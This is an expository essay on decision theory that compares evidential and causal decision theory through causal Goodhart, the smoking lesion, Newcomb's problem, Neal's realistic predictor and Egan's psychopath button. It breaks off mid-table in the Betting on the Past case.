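# Acting on a Correlated Variable: Goodhart's Law, Newcomb's Problem and the Causal Role of Predictions

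## Signs, causes and the two decision theories

Decision theory is the study of how a person should choose when the results are uncertain. In most versions, the person should weigh each possible outcome by its probability. Theorists disagree about which probability to use when an act is correlated with a good outcome but does not cause it. Under evidential decision theory (EDT), such an act is worth doing because it is evidence that the outcome will occur, while under causal decision theory (CDT), only what the act would cause matters. Philosophers have debated the two theories since around 1970 without settling the question.

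Buying life insurance in order to live longer would be an ordinary example of such an act. In *Causal Laws and Effective Strategies*, the philosopher Nancy Cartwright (1979) quotes a letter from TIAA-CREF, a company that insured college teachers. The company admitted that owning one of its life insurance policies would not make her live longer, but added that its policyholders did live longer, on average, than the customers of commercial insurers serving the general public. In a later address, *How To Do Things With Causes*, Cartwright (2009) explained that college professors tend to have healthy habits and good basic health. Among people who are alike in those two respects, being a professor makes no further difference to how long they live. In statistical terms, health and habits screen off the profession (and the policy that comes with it) from long life, which means that the correlation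 vanishes once one conditions on them.

### Goodhart's law and its causal kind

The policy in this story is a proxy, a variable that people observe or pursue instead of the outcome they want because the two are correlated. The economist Charles Goodhart gave the best-known warning about proxies in a 1975 paper on British monetary policy, where he wrote that any pattern found in past data "will tend to collapse" when someone starts using it to control events. Later writers extended Goodhart's law to many ways a measure can fail. In 2017 the researcher Scott Garrabrant sorted these into four kinds (regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial), of which only the causal kind matters here.

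In causal Goodhart, the proxy and the goal are correlated but the proxy does not cause the goal, so changing the proxy does not change the goal. The correlation can arise because the goal causes the proxy. For example, being rich leads people to eat more caviar, but eating caviar does not make them rich. It can also arise from a common cause, as when good health improves a professor's career and lengthens their life. The proxy remains useful for purposes other than changing the goal. A researcher looking for people likely to live to ninety could sensibly start with TIAA's list of customers, because picking names from the list does not affect whatever made those people healthy.

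The label has a second, slightly different meaning. In *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) describe the causal kind as a collapse caused by the action of the regulator, meaning whoever is using the measure. One of their examples is a planner who uses a model of wind speeds to decide where to build windmills. The model may be right, but enough windmills in one area will slow the wind and make the model wrong. They also give the simpler example of a teacher who alters grades, which raises the measure without affecting learning. The insurance example resembles the altered grades more than the windmills. One more customer who buys a policy to live longer barely changes TIAA's statistics, and the purchase is pointless even if those statistics stay accurate.

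Goodhart's own law is even further from the insurance example. In *What is Goodhart's Law?*, Steele (1999) stresses that the law concerns genuine regularities that depend heavily on the institutions in place when the data were collected. Steele considers spurious correlations a real hazard, but not the point of the law. The spurious case is the important one for decision theory, because the act never had any influence over the outcome.

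### Observing an act and intervening on it

P(outcome | act) is easy to confuse with P(outcome | do(act)). The first is the probability of the outcome given that someone performs the act, and one can estimate it by counting how often the outcome occurs among people who do. The second is the probability the outcome would have if an intervention set the act from outside, so that its usual causes no longer determined it. On a causal diagram, this means erasing the arrows that lead into the act. For TIAA policies and long life, the first probability is high, while the second is just the buyer's ordinary chance of a long life.

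Cartwright's 1979 paper contains a formula for calculating the effect of a strategy from ordinary frequencies, provided one knows which other factors cause the goal. Let G be the goal, S the strategy, and K₁, K₂ and so on the possible combinations of the other causal factors. The ordinary conditional probability breaks down as

P(G | S) = Σ P(G | S, Kⱼ) × P(Kⱼ | S)

and Cartwright's measure replaces the final term:

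Σ P(G | S, Kⱼ) × P(Kⱼ)

The conditional probability and Cartwright's measure differ only in how they weight each background. The conditional probability uses the background's frequency among people who follow the strategy, while Cartwright's measure uses its frequency in the whole population, because adopting the strategy does not change anyone's background. If the strategy is uncorrelated with the other causes, both measures use the same weights and give the same result. On Cartwright's account, a strategy is effective when the weighted sum exceeds the goal's overall probability.

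Conditional probabilities can hide a real cause as well as suggest a false one. Suppose smoking causes heart disease, exercise prevents it even more strongly, and smokers exercise much more than nonsmokers. Then smokers may have less heart disease overall than nonsmokers, even though smoking raises the risk among both exercisers and non-exercisers. Statisticians call this reversal Simpson's paradox, and separating exercisers from non-exercisers removes it.

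Knowing what to separate, however, takes causal knowledge. Cartwright illustrates this with graduate admissions at Berkeley, where women had a higher rejection rate than men overall but about the same rate within most departments. Women had applied more often to departments that rejected most of their applicants. That was a fair defence against a charge of discrimination, because applying to an oversubscribed department causes rejections. Nobody would have accepted this defence if the gap had vanished only when applicants were sorted by roller-skating skill. Cartwright concludes that the distinction between effective and ineffective strategies rests on causal laws and cannot come from correlations alone.

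Thirty years later Cartwright still held that conclusion but called her argument for it "badly flawed". The formula gives the result of changing the strategy while every other cause stays fixed, but real actions usually change other causes too. She recounts that when California quickly cut class sizes across the whole state, there were not enough qualified teachers or classrooms, and reading scores did not improve. Decision theorists avoid this difficulty in their imagined cases by stipulating what causes what.

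### The two formulas

Both theories tell a person to choose the act with the highest expected utility, an average of the values of the possible outcomes weighted by their probabilities. Write u(A, S) for the value of doing act A when the world is in state S, and let the probabilities be the chooser's own degrees of belief. EDT uses probabilities conditional on the act:

EDT: V(A) = Σ P(S | A) × u(A, S)

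CDT uses probabilities that reflect only the act's influence:

CDT: U(A) = Σ P(S | do(A)) × u(A, S)

EDT evaluates an act A by how well one can expect things to go given that one does A, while CDT evaluates it by how well things would go if one brought A about, holding fixed the probabilities of whatever A does not influence.

The causal formula has several versions. The philosopher Robert Stalnaker (1980), in *Letter to David Lewis*, proposed an early one, in a letter he had sent in 1972. He replaced P(S | A) with the probability of a conditional statement, "if I were to do A, S would obtain". David Lewis, the recipient, later preferred

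U(A) = Σ P(K) × u(A, K)

where each K is a complete hypothesis about how the things the chooser cares about do and do not depend causally on the act. This is close in form to Cartwright's measure, which also weights the background by its unconditional probability. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory*, the different versions make equivalent recommendations whenever a case meets their background assumptions. Writing the formula with do(A) carries an assumption of its own, that to choose an act is to intervene on it, and some philosophers reject that.

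In most decisions, EDT and CDT recommend the same act. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a student who reasons that studying is wasted effort whether he is going to pass or fail, and concludes that he should not study. He ignores the fact that studying makes passing more likely. Both theories avoid this mistake, because studying is evidence of passing by virtue of helping to cause it. The theories can disagree only when an act is evidence for a state that it does nothing to bring about.

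### The smoking lesion

The statistician R. A. Fisher suggested that smoking and lung cancer might go together because a genetic factor caused both. Smoking does cause cancer, but philosophers have kept the structure of his suggestion in an imaginary case called the smoking lesion. In this case, a lesion makes people want to smoke and also causes cancer, while smoking itself is harmless.

To make the conflict exact, suppose 20% of people have the lesion. Of these, 80% smoke, compared with 20% of people without it. Whether or not they smoke, 50% of people with the lesion and 5% of people without it get cancer. In a population of 1,000, the figures are as follows.

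| | Smokers | Abstainers | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| People with the lesion | 160, of whom 80 get cancer | 40, of whom 20 get cancer | 200, of whom 100 get cancer |
| People without the lesion | 160, of whom 8 get cancer | 640, of whom 32 get cancer | 800, of whom 40 get cancer |
| Risk of cancer | 88 in 320, or 27.5% | 52 in 680, or 7.65% | 140 in 1,000, or 14% |

Smokers get cancer more than three times as often as abstainers. But if an intervention made everybody smoke, 200 people would still have the lesion and 140 would have cancer, and the numbers would be the same if it made everybody abstain. P(cancer | do(smoke)) and P(cancer | do(abstain)) are therefore both 14%.

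Now let the pleasure of smoking be worth 10 and cancer minus 100. EDT, applied to the raw frequencies, gives

- smoking: 10 − 0.275 × 100 = −17.5
- abstaining: −0.0765 × 100 = −7.65

and so favours abstaining. CDT gives

- smoking: 10 − 0.14 × 100 = −4
- abstaining: −0.14 × 100 = −14

and so favours smoking, by exactly the value of the pleasure. Almost everyone who accepts the story sides with CDT here. A person who gives up smoking in this world gives up something enjoyable and gets no protection in return. The phrase "raw frequencies" matters, though, because many defenders of EDT reply that a person who feels the urge to smoke already has the bad news before choosing.

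CDT does not require the chooser to be certain about the causes. Stalnaker imagined a man who thinks it equally likely that a genetic disposition explains the correlation and that smoking causes cancer. Using the numbers above, suppose that if smoking does cause cancer, it raises the risk from 7.65% to 27.5%. Averaging over the two hypotheses, CDT gives −10.75 for smoking and −10.82 for abstaining, almost a tie. If the man's confidence that smoking causes cancer rises above about 50.4%, CDT recommends abstaining. The EDT figures stay the same however confident he is, because both hypotheses predict the same frequencies.

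*What Nozick Did for Decision Theory* (Schmidtz and Wright, 2008) retells a similar case from Robert Nozick, the philosopher who brought Newcomb's problem into print. Joe knows that his father is either Stu or Tom. Stu died of a disease that his children can inherit, and the same inheritance inclines people towards academic work. Joe would like to be an academic, but he considers becoming an athlete because athletes are less likely to be Stu's children. Nozick thought it would be wild to choose a career that way, since nothing Joe does now can affect who his father was.

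### Newcomb's problem

Nozick published the problem in 1969 and credited it to the physicist William Newcomb. A player faces a transparent box holding 1,000 dollars and an opaque box holding either a million dollars or nothing. The player can take the opaque box alone (one-boxing) or both boxes (two-boxing). A predictor has already forecast the choice and put the million in the opaque box only if it forecast one-boxing. The player knows all this and knows that the predictor is usually right.

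| | Predictor foresaw one-boxing | Predictor foresaw two-boxing |
|---|---|---|
| Player takes one box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Player takes both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Nozick described the player as having enormous confidence in the predictor. Schmidtz and Wright put the accuracy at 90% so that they could calculate with it. For EDT, one-boxing makes it 90% likely that the million is there, and two-boxing makes it 10% likely:

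- one box: 0.9 × 1,000,000 = 900,000 dollars
- both boxes: 0.1 × 1,001,000 + 0.9 × 1,000 = 101,000 dollars

EDT therefore favours one box by a wide margin. CDT favours taking both, because the choice cannot affect a prediction that has already been made. If p is the player's probability that the million is in the box, one-boxing is worth 1,000,000 × p dollars and two-boxing is worth 1,000,000 × p + 1,000. Taking both is worth 1,000 dollars more, whatever p is. The table leads to the same conclusion without probabilities, because the bottom row beats the top row in each column, which decision theorists call dominance.

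Dominance was also the student's argument for not studying, so it should be used only when the columns describe states that the chooser's act does not affect. Schmidtz and Wright show how much the choice of columns matters by relabelling them "predictor is correct" and "predictor is mistaken". One-boxing then pays a million in the first column and nothing in the second, two-boxing pays 1,000 and 1,001,000, and neither act is better in both. With a 90% chance that the predictor is correct, one-boxing looks like the obvious choice. A causal decision theorist can reply that whether the predictor is correct depends on the act. If the predictor foresaw one-boxing, taking one box makes the forecast correct and taking both makes it mistaken. CDT therefore cannot treat the predictor's correctness as a fixed background.

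The 90% figure is also ambiguous, as the philosopher Isaac Levi noticed. A natural reading of "right 90% of the time" is that 90% of the players whom the predictor expects to one-box do so, and likewise for two-boxing. EDT instead uses the probability that the predictor foresaw one-boxing given that the player one-boxes, which can be very different. Suppose the predictor expects only one player in ten to one-box. Out of 100 players, 9 one-box as predicted, and another 9 one-box although they were expected to take both boxes. Someone who one-boxes then has only an even chance of getting the million. EDT still favours one-boxing, because just 1 of the 82 two-boxers finds a million in the opaque box, but the expected gain from one-boxing falls by nearly half. The standard statement of the problem avoids the ambiguity by giving the probabilities conditional on the player's act.

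The predictor does not have to be very good for the theories to conflict. Let a be the accuracy, the same for both choices. One-boxing has an evidential value of 1,000,000 × a, and two-boxing has a value of 1,000,000 × (1 − a) + 1,000. One-boxing comes out ahead when

2,000,000 × a > 1,001,000

which is to say, at any accuracy above 50.05%. A predictor who is right 51% of the time is barely better than a coin, and EDT already values one-boxing at 510,000 dollars and two-boxing at 491,000. Lewis (1979), in *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem*, gives the general result. If r is the value of the thousand divided by the value of the million, the theories disagree whenever the average of the two accuracies (one for players who take the thousand and one for players who decline it) exceeds (1 + r)/2. For a player to whom the thousand matters a tenth as much as the million, the threshold is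 55%. Lewis used the low threshold to argue that such problems are common. Another person in the same situation, who thinks somewhat as the chooser does, can serve as the predictor.

### Two graphs of the same shape

A causal graph has an arrow from each cause to its direct effect. Without the payoffs, the two cases look like this:

```
smoking  ←  lesion  →  cancer

choice   ←  player's earlier state  →  prediction  →  contents of opaque box
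```

The player's earlier state is whatever the predictor examined to make the forecast, such as the player's character or habits of thought. In both graphs, a common cause influences both the act and what the chooser cares about most. Neither graph has an arrow from the act to the state that fixes the large payoff, because smoking does not cause the lesion and taking one box does not put money in it. The act itself contributes a small, certain gain, either the pleasure of a cigarette or the extra 1,000 dollars from taking both boxes.

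In Newcomb's problem, the player's choice must have no effect on the forecast. Lewis points out that the forecast need not come before the choice, and could happen at the same moment or afterwards, as long as this condition holds. If the choice did influence the forecast, one-boxing would be a way of getting the million, and both theories would favour it.

Stalnaker discussed both cases in his letter and treated them alike. If an act is evidence for a good state but does nothing to bring it about, he wrote, "only an ostrich" would treat the evidence as a reason to act. On this view, the one-boxer makes the same error as someone who buys a TIAA policy to live longer, and Newcomb's problem is a case of causal Goodhart.

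Many people who agree about the smoking lesion disagree about Newcomb's problem. The entry *Causal Decision Theory* on the Alignment Forum, a research discussion website, records the common reaction that CDT seems the more reasonable theory in the smoking lesion but unreasonable in Newcomb's problem. Differences between the cases might justify this reaction. The lesion is a medical condition that happens to make smoking attractive, and the correlation comes from counting people who may never have thought about lesions. The predictor is trying to forecast this very choice, including any reasoning about predictors that leads to it. A smoker who works out the causal structure and smokes does not acquire a lesion by doing so, whereas a player who works out the causal structure and takes both boxes has probably done what the predictor expected. The dispute between the two theories is whether that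 difference gives the player a reason to take one box, even though the graph still has no arrow from the choice to the money, or whether one-boxing is the same mistake as giving up smoking to avoid the cancer that the lesion causes.

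## The causal view: choose an act for its effects

For a causal decision theorist, one-boxing and giving up cigarettes in the smoking lesion problem are the same mistake. The best-known decision theory of the 1970s, which Richard Jeffrey set out in 1965, provided no way to classify this as a mistake because it did not mention causes. In *Causal Decision Theory*, Lewis (1981) granted that Jeffrey's kind of theory was simpler, but argued that it gives the wrong answer in Newcomb's problem and similar cases.

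### Counterfactuals and dependency hypotheses

Gibbard and Harper (1981), in *Counterfactuals and Two Kinds of Expected Utility*, a paper they had circulated in 1976 and first published in 1978, start from ordinary deliberation. Someone facing a major decision asks, for each possible act, what would happen if they performed it. The answers are counterfactuals, statements of the form "if I were to do A, S would obtain". Stalnaker had suggested using the probabilities of such statements in his letter to Lewis, and Gibbard and Harper built a theory on the idea. If A □→ S stands for the counterfactual and D(S) for the desirability of S, the expected utility of an act is

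U(A) = Σ P(A □→ S) × D(S)

In *Counterfactuals and Causal Decision Theory*, Dorst describes this as a now standard way to formulate the causal theory. The other kind, evidential expected utility, uses P(S | A) instead.

In most decisions, P(S | A) equals the probability of the counterfactual "if I did A, S would obtain". If a person does A, the counterfactual is true exactly when S obtains, so P(S | A) is the probability of the counterfactual given A. This is also its unconditional probability, as long as doing A is no evidence for or against the counterfactual.

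In Newcomb's problem, taking only one box is evidence that the million is in it. Suppose a player thinks it 50% likely that the million is there and trusts the predictor to be right 90% of the time. "If I took one box, I would get a million" is true exactly when the million is there, so the player gives it a probability of 50%. Given that the player takes one box, that probability rises to 90%. Gibbard and Harper use the 50% figure because taking one box has no effect on whether the million is in it.

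In their own example, King David wants to send for Bathsheba, another man's wife, but fears a revolt. He has read that charismatic kings tend to act justly and rarely fall to revolts, while uncharismatic kings tend to act unjustly and often fall. Uncharismatic kings fall because of their sneaky, ignoble bearing, which they cannot change, and not because of their unjust acts. Sending for Bathsheba would be evidence that David lacks charisma, so EDT advises against it. CDT advises him to send for her (morality aside), because his charisma is already fixed.

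Lewis's formula uses hypotheses about causal dependence, which he calls dependency hypotheses, instead of counterfactuals. *Egan and Agents* gives a simple case, taken from the philosopher Huw Price, in which an oncoming migraine makes people crave chocolate but chocolate does not cause migraines. A chocolate lover has two hypotheses to consider. Either a migraine is coming whatever she eats, or none is coming whatever she eats. Under both, eating the chocolate brings enjoyment and abstaining does not.

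Lewis insists on weighting these hypotheses by the chooser's unconditional credences (degrees of belief). The reason is easiest to see in a breakdown by Gallow (2020), in *The Causal Decision Theorist’s Guide to Managing the News*. Let K stand for everything that the act does not influence, and C for everything that it may influence. The evidential value of an act is then

V(A) = Σ P(K | A) × Σ P(C | K, A) × u(A, K, C)

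An act can affect this total by helping to bring C about, which changes P(C | K, A), or merely by being a sign of K, which changes P(K | A). CDT keeps the first effect and removes the second by replacing P(K | A) with P(K). If Lewis had used conditional credences, his formula would have been the same as EDT's.

Causal decision theorists all recommend taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem, and Lewis thought that they "differ mainly in matters of emphasis and formulation". Rabinowicz recalls in *Letters from Long Ago* that, as a young follower of Gibbard and Harper, he found this too conciliatory and wrote a paper saying so.

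### Dominance and managing the news

The dominance argument for taking both boxes does not depend on any of these formulas. Nozick illustrated it by imagining a friend who sits behind the boxes and can see into the opaque one. The friend cannot speak, but the player knows the friend would advise taking both boxes whether the opaque one held a million or nothing.

*Evidential and Causal Decision* gives a numerical example of how dominance fails when the act influences the states, as it did for the student who decided not to study. Passing the exam is worth 1 to the student after studying and 5 without studying. Failing is worth −8 after studying and −2 without. Not studying is better by 4 if the student passes and by 6 if the student fails. But studying raises the chance of passing from 20% to 90%, so studying has an expected utility of 0.1 and not studying has −0.6.

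Defenders of EDT accept a dominance argument only if the act neither affects the state nor provides evidence about it. In Newcomb's problem, the choice doesn't affect the prediction but is evidence about it, so an evidentialist can agree that two-boxing pays more whatever was predicted and still reject the argument for two-boxing. Causalists reply that evidence of a favorable prediction is no reason to take only one box, because the choice cannot change the prediction.

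Causal decision theorists express this by saying that people who follow EDT are "managing the news". Gallow illustrates the charge with a television game. Door 1 hides either a million dollars or nothing, and door 2 always hides 10,000. The contestant may open both. Before filming, the producers used software to analyse the contestant's social media accounts, and put the million behind door 1 only if the software predicted that the contestant would leave door 2 shut. The software is right 51% of the time. By EDT's calculation, opening only door 1 is worth 510,000 dollars and opening both is worth 500,000, so the contestant should open only door 1 and give up a guaranteed 10,000 dollars.

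Jeffrey held that preferring an act is the same as preferring the news of that act, since the chooser makes the news. Gallow concludes from the game that the two preferences can differ. A contestant should open both doors, even though they should be sorry to learn that they are about to do so.

### A predictor who could exist

Some philosophers consider Newcomb's problem too fanciful to settle anything. In 2014 Arif Ahmed, a defender of EDT, called a version with a 90% accurate predictor science-fictional and said that it "never has faced and never will face any real person". The statistician Radford Neal disputes this in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two* (2026). He describes a predictor who uses only present-day methods and exceeds 50.05% accuracy, the level above which the two theories conflict.

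The method works because groups of people differ, on average, in almost everything. The predictor sorts players by ordinary attributes, such as whether they were born in North America, have taken a philosophy course, are shorter than 180 centimetres, and have a brain volume above 1,300 cubic centimetres. These four attributes give 16 categories. The attributes do not have to cause anyone's choice. Height, for example, could help because it correlates with sex, which might be related to how people choose.

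The predictor also has to be equally accurate about one-boxers and two-boxers, or the task would be trivial. Stalnaker recalled that he was not puzzled when he first heard of a predictor who was right 90% of the time, because he assumed that almost everyone would take both boxes. The predictor could then forecast two-boxing every time and be right about most people while being wrong about every one-boxer.

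Neal shows how a predictor can be equally accurate for one-boxers and two-boxers. Suppose 80% of people belong to a group in which 5% would one-box, and the other 20% belong to a group in which 55% would. A predictor who always forecasts the majority choice of the player's group is right about 73.3% of one-boxers and 89.4% of two-boxers. If the predictor instead forecasts one-boxing for everyone in the smaller group and for a random 13.9% of the larger one, the accuracy is 77.0% for both kinds of player.

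Learning how each group behaves would take some deceit. People's answers to a hypothetical question do not reliably show what they would do with real money, so the predictor has to stage the game for a sample of people and convince them, perhaps with bribed witnesses, of an accuracy that nobody has yet achieved. If the data from that sample do not support the claimed accuracy, the predictor claims a lower accuracy to new people, and repeats this until the claimed and achieved accuracy match and the predictor can tell players the truth.

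Neal is nearly certain that this would reach an accuracy substantially above 50.05%, but he does not give a single estimate. He does most of his calculations at 70% and gives examples in which the best possible accuracy is 70.7%, 77.0% and 94.1%. The populations in these examples are invented, so they show only that such accuracies are mathematically possible.

The closest thing to real data is an experiment that the psychologists Eldar Shafir and Amos Tversky reported in 1992. They told 40 people that a computer program had used their answers to earlier questions to predict their choice in a Newcomb problem. The program did not exist, and the stakes were only about a dollar. Of the 40 people, 65% took one box. Shafir and Tversky afterwards found a simple rule, based on the earlier answers, that would have correctly predicted about 70% of the one-boxers and 71% of the two-boxers. Neal warns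 that this accuracy is probably too high, because they chose the rule using the same 40 people they tested it on.

The theories conflict only if each player believes that the predictor's accuracy across the population also applies to them, given everything they know about themselves. Neal criticises a published story in which the predictor asks a philosophy student only whether she studies philosophy. She knows that philosophy students nearly always take both boxes, so she can work out that the opaque box is empty before she decides. Her choice then gives her no new evidence about the box, so EDT also recommends taking both.

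Neal proves that players should trust the predictor at exactly its stated accuracy if they don't know which category they are in, or if they know their category but nothing they know distinguishes it from the others. Private knowledge can change the accuracy they should assume. In one of Neal's calculations with a 70% accurate predictor, players know whether they have a certain trait that the predictor ignores. If one person in five has the trait, those who do should put the accuracy at about 56%, and everyone else should put it at about 73%. This case doesn't meet Neal's strict definition of Newcomb's problem, which requires the same accuracy for everyone. But even 56% is well above EDT's 50.05% threshold for taking one box, so EDT would still recommend one box and CDT would still recommend two.

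Neal's disagreement with Ahmed is narrower than it first appears. Ahmed was writing about 90% accuracy, which is higher than in most of Neal's examples, and Neal expects practical, ethical and financial obstacles to stop anyone from running the game. He also says that whether real players would meet the condition about their beliefs is an empirical question that nobody is likely to settle. Ahmed could therefore be right that no one will ever face the problem. But Neal does undermine the suggestion that the problem is science fiction, and with it the excuse that we cannot trust ordinary judgement in such a strange case. He limits his claim to moderately good predictors. He thinks near-perfect prediction would require simulating the player's thoughts, and argues that CDT would then recommend taking one box.

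### One prediction for everyone

Neal introduces an "impersonal" Newcomb problem to show that ordinary judgement favours two-boxing. In this version, the predictor makes one prediction for the whole population. Everybody's opaque box contains a million if most people would one-box, and is empty otherwise. Players learn only the size of the majority, not which choice it favours. They might know, for example, that either 80% or 20% of adults in Toronto would one-box.

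A player who starts out thinking the two possibilities equally likely, and who sees herself as a typical Torontonian, should treat her own choice as evidence about the majority. She has an 80% chance of one-boxing if one-boxers are the majority and a 20% chance if they are not. By Bayes' rule,

P(one-boxers are the majority | she one-boxes) = (0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.8

The same calculation gives an 80% chance that the box is empty if she takes both. EDT then values taking one box at 800,000 dollars and taking both at 201,000. But her choice did not determine what most of Toronto would do. The two-boxers also always go home with 1,000 dollars more than the one-boxers, so nobody can argue for one-boxing on the grounds that one-boxers end up richer.

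The impersonal problem is one step in a longer argument that begins with the smoking lesion, where nearly everyone agrees that one should smoke. Neal then changes the story so that everybody wants to smoke and the lesion affects which decision rule people follow. Those with the lesion tend to follow CDT and smoke, and those without it tend to abstain. People can no longer detect the lesion by noticing a craving, so smoking really is bad news. Neal thinks one should still smoke, because the causal structure has not changed. The impersonal problem replaces the lesion with the many influences that Torontonians share, from genes to a popular book. The standard problem then adds a separate prediction for each player.

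For this final step Neal imagines a town settled by Norwegians and Italians, where a predictor achieves 80% accuracy, perhaps by using church membership lists, library records or bowling scores. A player cannot tell which of these matter or how they relate to her choice. Neal argues that whatever the full causal story is, she would see that she should take both boxes if she knew it, so she should take both even without knowing it. He suspects people one-box because they cannot picture so many possible causes at once, whereas the lesion story has only two cases to imagine.

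Ahmed had already answered an argument of this form. The philosopher John Pollock supposed that a gene explains the predictor's success and that players can take a test for the gene. Once players know the result, they should take both boxes whatever it is, so Pollock concluded that they should take both without the test. Ahmed replied that the two problems differ because the choice is a sign of what is in the box only before the test. Treating this difference as irrelevant assumes that EDT is false. Neal responds with the altered smoking story, in which EDT seems to recommend paying to find out whether one has the lesion and then smoking whatever the answer, which he finds clearly irrational.

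The altered smoking story is a serious challenge to anyone who would smoke in the original case but take one box. The step from the impersonal problem to the standard one is weaker. When all the boxes have the same contents, one-boxers and two-boxers in the same game find the same thing inside. With individual predictions, the contents differ between the two groups, and this difference is what impresses one-boxers. Neal also acknowledges that some people would one-box even in the impersonal problem, and he has no argument against them that doesn't rely on causal intuitions.

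### The psychopath button

In 2007 the philosopher Andy Egan described the best-known counterexample to CDT. Paul can press a button that kills all psychopaths. He would like to live in a world without psychopaths, but he would much rather live with them than die. He is quite confident that only a psychopath would press such a button. Pressing it would not make Paul a psychopath, but it would be strong evidence that he already is one, in which case the button would kill him. According to Egan, "pretty much everyone" agrees that Paul should not press it.

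To see what CDT recommends, suppose the outcomes have these values:

| | Paul is not a psychopath | Paul is a psychopath |
|---|---|---|
| Paul presses | 10 | −100 |
| Paul refrains | 0 | 0 |

Suppose also that the probability that Paul is a psychopath is 90% if he presses and 1% if he refrains, and that he begins by thinking it 5% likely that he will press. His unconditional credence that he is a psychopath is then 0.05 × 0.9 + 0.95 × 0.01, or 5.45%. CDT uses this figure:

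- pressing: 0.9455 × 10 − 0.0545 × 100 = about 4
- refraining: 0

CDT therefore recommends pressing. EDT uses the 90% and values pressing at −89, so it recommends refraining. Neither act dominates the other here, because pressing is better in one column and worse in the other, so the choice depends on the probabilities. Egan objects that CDT uses the wrong ones. It uses the unconditional credences that Lewis considered essential, and these make pressing look safe.

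One reply is that Paul has stopped thinking too soon. As he becomes inclined to press, his credence that he is a psychopath should rise. If he becomes certain that he will press, it reaches 90%, and CDT now values pressing at −89 and tells him to refrain. If he becomes certain that he will refrain, the credence falls to 1%, pressing is worth 8.9, and CDT tells him to press. (CDT has the same instability when someone tries to flee from Death, who has predicted where they will go.)

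James Joyce and Frank Arntzenius, building on work by Brian Skyrms, hold that a chooser should keep revising how likely he thinks he is to choose each act until the advice stops changing. For Paul this happens when he thinks he is about 9% likely to press. At that point pressing and not pressing both have an expected value of 0.

With this reply, CDT no longer implies that Paul should simply press, but it doesn't clearly imply that he should refrain. In the versions Gallow describes, someone who reaches the balance point may choose at random with the balancing probabilities, or perhaps pick either act. Pressing would then be permissible for Paul. Yet if he presses, he immediately has reason to think he has probably killed himself, and he could have foreseen this while deliberating. Anyone who shares Egan's judgement that pressing is wrong will want a theory that rules it out.

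### News about the world and news about the act

Gallow thinks that CDT was right to object to managing the news but went too far in ignoring all of it. An act can carry news about how good the world already is, such as whether there is a million behind the door. The chooser should disregard this, because nothing they do will alter it. But an act can also carry news about how much good it will do compared with the alternative, and Gallow argues that a causalist should care about that. For a choice between A and B, the measure is how much better A would make things than B, given that the person does A:

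I(A over B, given A) = Σ P(K | A) × [u(A, K) − u(B, K)]

The chooser calculates the corresponding figure for B, given B, and prefers the act with the higher result. The formula uses the conditional probabilities that Lewis excluded, but applies them to the difference between the two acts, so any value the chooser would get either way cancels out.

With the numbers above, Paul's options come out as

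- pressing: 0.1 × 10 + 0.9 × (−100) = −89
- refraining: 0.99 × (−10) + 0.01 × 100 = −8.9

If Paul presses, he has probably killed himself, and if he refrains, he has probably missed a safe chance to rid the world of psychopaths. Killing himself is far worse, so under Gallow's rule he should refrain, however likely he initially thought he was to press. In Newcomb's problem, two-boxing scores 1,000 and one-boxing scores −1,000, however accurate the predictor is, because the million cancels out. The rule therefore gives the same answer as EDT about the button and CDT about the boxes.

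When there are more than two options, the comparisons can run in a circle, with A beating B, B beating C and C beating A. Gallow ranks the comparisons by strength and drops the weakest ones that would complete a circle. This has a surprising consequence in a case by Jack Spencer and Ian Wells. A player points to one of two boxes and receives what is in it. A predictor has put 100 dollars in whichever box she expected the player not to choose. She is always right about people who point with their left hand and no better than chance about people who point with their right, but pointing with the right hand costs a dollar. Pointing to a given box with the left hand is therefore always a dollar better than pointing to it with the right, whatever the predictor did. But people who point with their left hand can expect to get nothing, while those who point with their right can expect 49 dollars after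 the fee.

Gallow's theory recommends the right hand, which another act dominates. He accepts this because the right hand seems to him to be the sensible choice, and he concludes that dominance is always a reason to choose an act, but that stronger reasons can sometimes override it. Nothing overrides it in Newcomb's problem, where there are only two options and the comparison favours taking both. But a causalist who treats the button as Gallow does can no longer defend two-boxing just by saying that it pays 1,000 dollars more in each column.

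## The evidential view: choose the act that is the best news

Evidential decision theory treats a choice as a piece of news that the chooser is able to make true. Richard Jeffrey gave the theory its standard form in *The Logic of Decision* (1965). In *Decision*, a later account, Jeffrey represents each option as a proposition, such as "I take one box", and measures its desirability by

des A = E(u | A)

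This is another way of writing V(A), but Jeffrey's measure also applies to propositions that nobody can choose. A person can prefer a sunny day tomorrow to a rainy one, and the theory ranks the two just as it ranks acts.

Causal influence still affects the ranking, because an act that helps to produce an outcome is usually evidence for it. Eells (1982), in *Rational Decision and Causality*, adapts an example of Jeffrey's about a dinner guest who must bring red or white wine and has forgotten whether the hosts plan to serve chicken or beef. White is worth 10 with chicken and −10 with beef, while red is worth 0 with chicken and 10 with beef. If chicken is 60% likely whichever bottle the guest brings, white has an expected value of 2 and red 4. But the hosts might adapt the meal to the wine, making chicken 90% likely given white and 30% likely given red. The expected values are then 8 for white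 and 7 for red, so the guest should now bring white, even though the calculation has no separate term for causal influence.

### A theory without causes

Jeffrey long held that decision theory should do without explicitly causal notions, as Joyce (2007) notes in *Are Newcomb Problems Really Decisions?* One attraction of this view is clarity, since probabilistic independence has an exact definition, whereas philosophers still disagree about what causation is. *Evidential and Causal Decision* counts this as an advantage of EDT and cites Bertrand Russell's wish to remove the word "cause" from philosophy.

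EDT also gives the same answer however one divides up the possibilities. In Newcomb's problem, the columns can describe what was predicted or whether the prediction was correct, and each act has the same chances of the same payoffs either way.

The philosopher Arif Ahmed has defended EDT in two books. Ahmed (2021), in *Evidential Decision Theory*, sums up the theory as "Do what you most want to learn that you will do." On this view, an option matters for what it indicates, and causing an outcome is only one way of indicating it. Ahmed also rejects the idea that decisions come from some part of a person that affects the world but is not affected by it. He thinks outside influences affect how people decide just as they affect how people digest food. If so, a choice being a symptom of something in the past is not odd.

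According to Weirich's (2015) review, Ahmed argues in the earlier book, *Evidence, Decision and Causality*, that EDT is simpler than CDT and gives rational advice. Simplicity would be a poor reason to accept a theory that gives bad advice, so much of the argument concerns particular cases. In Betting on the Past, Alice is highly confident that the past determines everything she does. She must take one of two bets on P, the proposition that the past determined that she would take the second bet.

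| | P is true | P is false |
|---|---|---|
| First bet | wins $10 | loses $1 |
| Second bet | wins $1 | loses $10 |

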